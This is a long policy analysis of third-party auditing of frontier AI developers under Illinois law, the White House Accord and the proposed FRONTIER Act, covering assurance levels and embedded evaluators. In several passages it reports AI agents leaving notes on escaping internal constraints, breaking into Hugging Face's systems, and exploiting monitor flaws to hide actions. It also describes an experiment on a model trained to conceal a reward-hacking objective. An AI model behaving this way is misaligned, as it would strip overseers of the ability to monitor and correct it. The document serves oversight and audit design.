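Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted report. The drafters evidently thought the state might sometimes obtain one, because they exempted any unredacted copy it holds from public-records requests. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

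Only the attorney general can sue. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer risks a penalty if it doesn't commission the audit, fails to publish or send a required document, doesn't report a critical safety incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or violates its own framework. An auditor who describes a material deviation from the framework may therefore give the attorney general grounds to sue, although redactions could hide the details the state would need to pursue the case.

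### The framework or the whole Act?

Lawyers disagree about how much of the Act the audit covers. DLA Piper describes an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, describes an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations", and Latham & Watkins takes the same view.

The statute requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. That section is headed "Frontier AI framework", but it also contains the rules on transparency reports, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, the ban on false statements and the limits on redaction. The auditor has to check all of these. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, registration with the state or protection for whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

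The drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole law, as in the same subsection, where they gave the auditor unredacted versions of materials published under "this Act". DLA Piper is therefore right about which section counts, though a reader could easily take its description to mean the framework alone.

The best evidence for the broader reading is in section 17, which lets a developer satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a federal one. The federal law must require outside audits of risk assessment and of critical safety incident reporting, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The drafters may have assumed that the Illinois audit also covers incident reporting, but that condition is a weak reason to ignore the law's own definition of the state audit.

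The difference might matter less in practice than on paper. The auditor has no duty to check whether a developer reported an incident within the 72 hours the Act allows. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents. If the framework commits the developer to prompt reporting, the auditor will come across a two-week delay as a breach of the framework.

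### What the White House Accord has outsiders check

In the one-page Accord that executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, each company promises four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

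The Accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under a timeline the White House announced on December 3, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same day, they will announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

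The auditor may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, so a company can meet it by signing a contract. There is no deadline for finishing an audit or acting on its results.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common or government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The Accord also leaves open what qualifications the auditor needs, what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read the findings, and what happens if the board ignores them. The companies have promised to meet regularly and write standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

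The phrase "as intended" causes a different problem, because the company decides what a safeguard is intended to do. In February 2026, OpenAI monitored its staff's use of a new coding model only after the fact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of monitoring doesn't protect against harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal use. An auditor could truthfully have found that the monitor was operating as intended, even though an agent could have caused harm before anyone checked.

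Even so, outside checks on controls could find things that a review of paperwork would miss. In August, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes press reports that earlier tests had produced cases of disconnected monitoring systems, and that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. A company with an excellent written policy on monitoring might still have a disconnected monitor, and someone would have to inspect the running system to find out.

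### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require up to two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size, with very large developers having to undergo both. The requirements would apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
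| Revenue over the past 36 months | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Compliance audit | Compliance audit, and assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |
| Frequency | Every year | Audit every year; IVO report at least every six months |
| First due | One year after the Act passes | IVO hired within a year of the first licence for an IVO able to take on the work |
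| Who gets the findings | The Commerce Department, the US attorney general, states that opt in, and the public, with redactions | The same, but the IVO also sends its full report straight to the Commerce Department |

A company that crosses a threshold later would have 90 days to comply if that is after the date in the table.

The bill would cover a different group of companies from the Illinois law because a company must exceed both money thresholds. A developer with revenue of $30 million a year that has spent $2 billion on AI counts as large under the bill but would not be covered in Illinois. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $300 million on AI in three years would be covered by the Illinois law but not by the bill.

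The federal compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one, even in wording. But it covers only compliance with the developer's framework, so it would not cover a missing transparency report or a false statement to the public. The bill makes up for this by giving a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. *Section-by-Section Summary*, the sponsors' guide to the bill, treats these requirements as binding on developers. Illinois lists ten subjects for a framework to address but sets no minimum for any of them.

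The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for risk from models that only the company's own staff use. Suppose an IVO finds that a company's monitors miss most attempts by agents to leave their test environment. It sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company on the same day. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must send the Under Secretary its response with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

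If the IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. None of this has to happen before a launch. A company could release a much stronger model in the fifth month after an IVO's report, and the bill wouldn't require it to wait for the next report.

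Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that broke its framework for 60 days could face up to $60 million. In Illinois, the limit might be $1 million if a court treated the whole breach as one first violation. The US attorney general or the attorney general of any state that had opted in could sue.

However, a developer wouldn't break the law just by failing the IVO's test. The fines under the IVO provisions are for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, not responding, not publishing, or misrepresenting the facts. A company could respond to the IVO's criticism by saying it planned to change nothing. The IVO would then give an unfavourable opinion, the Under Secretary would receive it, and the public would see at least a redacted version of the criticism. That might embarrass the company into acting, but wouldn't require it to.

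The government could give orders only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court.

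The power of the IVO's findings therefore depends heavily on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster of the specified size. Under a literal reading, a risk is present as soon as it exists, so the Secretary might be able to act on a material chance of a disaster several years away. A court would probably apply something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent". Fathom, which wants the government to press companies to fix weaknesses earlier, also seems to read the bill more narrowly.

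If Congress passed the bill before 2028, Illinois might never enforce its audit requirement. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in this area, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 315 among the laws the bill targets.

### A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework

Suppose a company promises in its framework that before each release, staff will ask the model ten questions about biological weapons, a vice-president will read the answers, and the company will release the model if the vice-president approves. The company follows this procedure every time, and the vice-president approves every release.

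An Illinois auditor would have to find that the company complied with this part of its framework. An auditor working under the Accord might find that the ten-question test operated as intended. The federal compliance auditor would report much the same as the Illinois one, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements ruled out such a framework. Only an IVO would have to report that ten questions can't show whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

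Conversely, a more careful company might promise outside testers 20 working days with every model and once give them only 18. Its auditor may have to report a deviation, although its models are probably much safer than those of the company with ten questions. A third company that read both audit reports might conclude that it should promise less.

The disclosure rules limit this temptation because a developer has to publish and justify any material change, so outsiders can at least see when it lowers its standards. A compliance audit is also useful when the framework is good. But readers need to know what the developer committed to in the framework before they treat a clean report as reassuring.

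### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards to stop any such model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

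OpenAI replied that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

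A compliance auditor could have established many of the facts from internal records, including which safeguards existed on release day, when OpenAI adopted its reading, and who approved it. OpenAI's defence would look strong if the records showed staff applying that reading long before the model reached the High level, but it would look like an excuse if the reading first appeared after the test results did.

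Even with the records, the auditor might not be able to determine what the framework required. The auditor would have to choose between a natural reading of the text and the meaning OpenAI says it intended, and neither state law specifies which to prefer. The auditor would also have to decide whether the "clarification" was really a change to the framework, which OpenAI would have to publish and justify. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have required auditors to list every passage too unclear to judge. SB 315 doesn't require this, though an auditor could include such a list among the recommendations.

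Even on OpenAI's reading, compliance depended on the model's long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admits in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had no robust tests for this. It used substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An auditor might reasonably have reported that OpenAI followed its procedure and that the procedure couldn't show whether the safeguards were necessary.

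The question of whether the controls worked is easier to answer here, and the answer doesn't depend on who was right about the framework. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its after-the-fact monitoring couldn't reliably prevent harm. It considered the remaining risk low because it had no evidence that the model tended to misbehave and believed the monitoring suggested that the model didn't. That judgement might have been sound, but no law required anyone outside OpenAI to review it.

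The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In Fortune that month, Nolan (2026) reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in makes OpenAI's lack of a good autonomy test look more serious, but it can't prove the February allegation because it involved later, more capable models.

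Critics also asked whether the July models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The company had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading of the threshold, the models had reached it. But he accepted that the wording was open to dispute, because it refers to security flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the models exploited might not qualify. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report. An auditor with the logs could have identified the flaws the models used, but couldn't have determined whether OpenAI had to stop, because the company's promise wasn't precise enough.

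### When the benefits outweigh the risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The simplest way to apply this test is to compare expected values. Let *B* be the expected benefit in dollars, *p* the probability of a catastrophe after mitigation, and *L* the loss if it happens. The model passes if *B* is greater than the expected loss, *pL*, which means *p* must be less than *B*/*L*.

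Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Then *B*/*L* is 0.02, so the benefits exceed the expected loss only if the probability of the catastrophe is below 2%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Passes |
| 1% | $10 billion | Passes |
| 2% | $20 billion | Break-even |
| 5% | $50 billion | Fails |

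No one can yet measure the probability that a release will lead to catastrophe well enough to tell 1% from 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 2% would take about 150 comparable releases without a catastrophe, because *n* trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n*. Developers haven't released that many comparable models, and each new one differs from the last in the abilities that matter for the risk. Safeguard tests measure only one of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as how often an attack on the filters succeeds.

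The benefit is uncertain too. The answer changes at 1% if the benefit is $10 billion and at 4% if it is $40 billion.

Whether a model passes can therefore depend on what "ensure" means. An assessor whose best estimate is 1%, but who thinks anything from 0.1% to 5% is plausible, could pass the model if a best estimate is enough, but would have to fail it if the standard is confidence that the benefits are greater. The bill doesn't say which standard applies. The Under Secretary could settle this by regulation, and that decision might affect more models than any improvement in testing.

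Defenders of the test can fairly reply that every rule about acceptable risk has this problem. A fixed limit of one in a million would be far harder to verify than 2%. Even capability thresholds depend on probabilities, because whoever sets one has to judge how likely a model above it is to cause a disaster. A ban on any catastrophic risk might stop every frontier model, including those that help hospitals find weaknesses in their networks. The break-even figure also gives an assessor something definite to ask for. The developer doesn't need to know the exact probability, but should have good evidence that it is below 2%. That evidence may be easy to provide for a model weaker than others that the public has used for months without trouble, but probably not for one that can break into well-protected systems on its own.

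Even if assessors could measure the probability perfectly, a model with large enough benefits could pass despite almost any risk. A model with $200 billion of benefits could pass with a 19% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The bill counts damage of $1 billion or more as a catastrophe, so a model with $20 billion of benefits could pass even if it were certain to cause a catastrophe just over the $1 billion threshold. The emergency powers would presumably cover a disaster that was certain, but it is less clear that they would cover a 19% chance of a much worse one.

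The people who would suffer also may not be the ones who benefit. Medicines regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but the patient who might suffer the side effect is usually the one who hopes to get better. Productivity gains at software companies elsewhere do little for people in a city that loses its electricity. The test also includes deaths without explaining how to compare them with money.

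The test may not require even a very cheap safeguard. Suppose a $1 million improvement would cut the probability from 1.9% to 0.1%, reducing the expected loss by $18 billion. The model already passes without it, and an IVO only has to recommend corrective actions "necessary" to reach an acceptable level. The Under Secretary could fix this by requiring developers to adopt any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Assessors could often apply this rule without knowing the total risk, because the safeguard is so cheap compared with the possible loss.

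The bill also doesn't specify what to compare the model with. If customers could get $19 billion of the $20 billion in benefits from models already on sale, the new model adds only $1 billion, and the break-even probability of harm falls from 2% to 0.1%. A developer would naturally prefer to count the whole $20 billion. If the assessor counts only the extra benefit, the developer could argue that only the extra risk should count too, because the older models also carry risks. That seems fair, but it requires the assessor to estimate two small probabilities and the difference between them.

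Assessing models one at a time can also hide how risks add up. If developers released ten models a year, each with an independent 1.9% chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, every one would pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 17%. Although the combined benefits of $200 billion would slightly exceed the expected loss of $190 billion, a country might sensibly refuse a 17% chance of a disaster on that scale.

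The drafters left much of this to be decided later. An organisation applying for an IVO licence must submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it will use to judge whether mitigation is acceptable, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before granting the licence. The first official decision on how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe might therefore be made on a licence application, before any IVO has assessed a developer.

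## How much auditors would see, and how sure they could be

How much a reader can rely on an audit depends on what the developer let the auditor see. A team that tested a model for three weeks through a customer interface and a team that spent two years inside the company could both report finding no problems, but the second team would have had a much better chance of finding them. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how confident the auditor is and how much the auditor took on trust.

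### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
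| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about every model, and the right to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size has taken place |
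| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus inspections of chips and buildings at short notice by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a way of cheating unknown to well-funded experts | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. AAL-1 is light enough that it wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries. Brundage and colleagues include it because evaluators can already do it and because it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was one of the first at this level. METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

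Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. It matches the best current practice and costs, they estimate very roughly, $300,000 to $600,000. They want AAL-2 soon for the leading developers, which might mean any company that in the past year has produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. An AAL-2 audit could cost $1 million or more, but the auditor would rely mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements and would look beyond a single model. They thought AAL-2 could be practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods.

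AAL-3 would need arrangements that the industry lacks. Someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors, an oversight body would have to receive their unredacted reports, and the developer would have to account reliably for its computing power. AAL-4 would also need chips and logs that reveal tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They modelled AAL-4 partly on arms control and suggested that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

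### Following one claim through the levels

Suppose a developer states that its staff never use a certain unreleased model without monitoring.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the monitoring policy, talks to the people in charge and gets a signed statement that staff follow it. The auditor can also test the model, but the tests show how it answers, not who else is using it. The auditor could report at most that the policy exists and that nothing in the documents contradicts the claim.

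At AAL-2, the auditor can compare a sample of the model's internal sessions with the monitor's records. If the monitor missed 1% of sessions, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A sample with no missed sessions is therefore strong evidence that the monitor missed less than 1% of the sessions in the log. But if an engineer runs the model on a machine that doesn't report to the log, no sample will include those sessions, and the auditor has to rely on somebody mentioning the machine in an interview. Monitors can also miss things on machines they cover. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions.

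An AAL-3 auditor can start from the developer's computing power instead of its log. Suppose the company's chips provided 10 million hours of computing last month, and training, customers and monitored staff use account for 9.7 million. The auditor can then demand an explanation for the other 300,000. This method is best at finding hidden training runs, which use enormous amounts of computing. A few engineers using a model without monitoring might need only a few thousand hours, which could easily be smaller than the measurement error. The auditor could therefore draw conclusions only about unmonitored use above a certain size.

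At AAL-4, the auditor would have tamper-evident records from the chips, could visit unannounced, and could reward employees for reporting computing power the company hadn't accounted for. Brundage and colleagues expect these methods to expose even fairly small hidden computing jobs. Only at this level could an auditor come close to confirming that a company trying to deceive them had never done something it denied doing.

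A claim about one model can be true but still mislead people about the company. An auditor might confirm that the developer monitors its flagship model while an experimental version with wider permissions runs unmonitored. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and it is part of the reason they want auditors to assess the whole company.

### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
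|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, especially with filters and refusals switched off | Abilities the testers failed to draw out; behaviour with other tools and settings |
| Model internals (the weights, and the activity inside the model as it works) | Signs that a model is hiding an ability or deliberately doing badly on tests | How the company uses and supervises the model |
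| Training records | Which behaviour the training rewarded; whether the training data contained the test questions | Changes to the filters and tools around the model after training |
| Compute logs | Large training runs or deployments that the company hasn't disclosed | Small jobs; the purpose of a run |
| Governance papers | Who approved a release, on what evidence and over whose objections | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
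| Staff interviews | Gaps between policy and practice; a habit of cutting corners | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |

Auditors with access to a company's data can find that its public account is misleading even if nothing in it is false. METR spent about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026 analysing Anthropic's internal data on how fast its AI development was speeding up. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have discovered this.

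An auditor also needs time to read what the company provides. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated OpenAI's records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, and they ended up with six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as far worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Full access to the logs would help an auditor much less if they had to rely on summaries like these.

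### The 2025 experiment with a hidden objective

Anthropic has tested whether deeper access helps investigators find something a model conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

During training, developers often score a model's answers with a second program, called a reward model, that imitates human approval. Reward models have quirks, and a model can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. For the experiment, the researchers trained their model on fictional documents about such quirks, including a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the quirks and trained it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited quirks it had encountered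 only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model through an interface, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to get the model to reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

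This result supports the case for deep access, though less strongly than the three-to-one split suggests. Only one team had restricted access, and it may have failed because of its methods or bad luck. The other three also had an unusually good clue, since they could search the training data for the fictional documents and read about the quirks directly. A real model might pick up a bad objective from millions of small rewards without any document describing it.

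The teams also knew there was something to find. A real auditor wouldn't know this, and would usually have to decide when to stop looking and report that nothing is wrong. All four teams examined the same altered model, so the experiment can't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a normal one. It also didn't involve a company that withheld records or argued over the scope of the work. The experiment is good evidence that investigators can sometimes find a hidden objective if they have the right materials, but it provides very little evidence about how reliable a clean audit report would be.

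### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about giving auditors access to their systems. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. An auditor who worked for several companies might pass one company's ideas to another. Export controls can forbid showing certain information to foreign nationals. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

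Most of the proposed protections against leaks come from other industries. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on monitored devices, and an audit team can divide the work so that few people see the most sensitive material. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of the business decisions it could influence. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks, and a professional body could also punish them.

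A secure testing environment can protect both sides, because the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't watch the tests and train for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this using specially protected chips and software from the nonprofit OpenMined. So far they have used it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use, which is one reason to think the highest assurance levels are still some way off.

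METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its monitoring, which ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers could still read internal code and documentation, talk to some technical staff and find serious flaws. This suggests that on-site review can be useful while the developer keeps control of its files. An auditor could still remember what they saw and later join a rival, although a required gap between auditing and industry jobs would reduce that risk.

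How much to publish is harder to settle. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose anything it removed. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report on the pace of the company's research, so METR couldn't publish its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would help competitors and show others how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

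His argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to keep a commercial advantage could also use it. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-3 could judge such redactions, because it would see the full report and could inspect the audit. They also propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

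### Why a single audit goes out of date

A developer can change a system's behaviour without retraining the model, for example by connecting a new tool, relaxing a filter, rewriting the model's standing instructions or sending some customers to a different version. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift", and it can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose a developer makes an important change every 60 days on average, at random times. The chance that it makes no important change in the *t* days after an audit is *e*^(−*t*/60), which is 61% for 30 days, 5% for 180 days and 0.2% for a year. Most of these changes may be harmless, but someone has to examine them to know. If audits were yearly, each report would almost certainly describe an earlier version of the system by the time the next audit was due.

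When METR and Redwood published their summary of the OpenAI pilot on October 22, it was already dated. They had assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. By publication, OpenAI had told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing parts, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A major training run, a release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, including the model's settings and behaviour, and alert the auditor when they moved outside the limits the audit had assumed. Each live certificate would list the conditions it depends on,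 such as the model version and the filters in use. Already at AAL-2, auditors would use statistical methods to confirm that the model they tested was the one customers were getting.

The difficult part is deciding how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new audit. Financial auditors have conventions for how large an error must be to count as material, but there is no agreed equivalent for changes to a model. Auditors will spend their time on trivial updates if the threshold is too low, while a threshold that is too high lets a company change its model substantially through a series of small updates without prompting a review.

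### Embedded evaluators

A team that works inside the company all year could notice many of these changes as they happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access whether or not its rivals did the same. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

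Amodei argued that a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can verify it. He said embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman endorsed the idea and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

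Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which covers attacks on models, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic announced the deal before the details were settled, and that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

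On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had brought in six METR researchers. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege and certain details of how the models are built.

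Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Knowing an evaluator's tier therefore helps readers judge its review of an Anthropic model.

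### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working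 with outside researchers and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI said its investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites Wall Street Journal sources who said the company accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

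OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The two accounts may be partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to METR could share something he considers part of that job but his employer considers confidential. A company is entitled to punish real leaks, but if staff don't know what counts as a leak, they are safest telling an assessor as little as possible. Auditors would then learn less from interviews, whatever access their contracts gave them.

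Clear rules made in advance would reduce the problem. Anthropic's rule for METR lets staff share almost anything outside a few named categories. OpenAI later adopted a list of approved employees for one of its assessors. Such a list also makes clear who may talk, but it gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet.

### The contracts OpenAI announced in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16.

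| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | One training run; a broader review of monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI staff use |
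| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit, because Apollo will test four specific claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can withhold information and request redactions for technical, security or trade-secret reasons. It can't do either solely because a finding is unfavourable.

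Conversations with staff are more restricted. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

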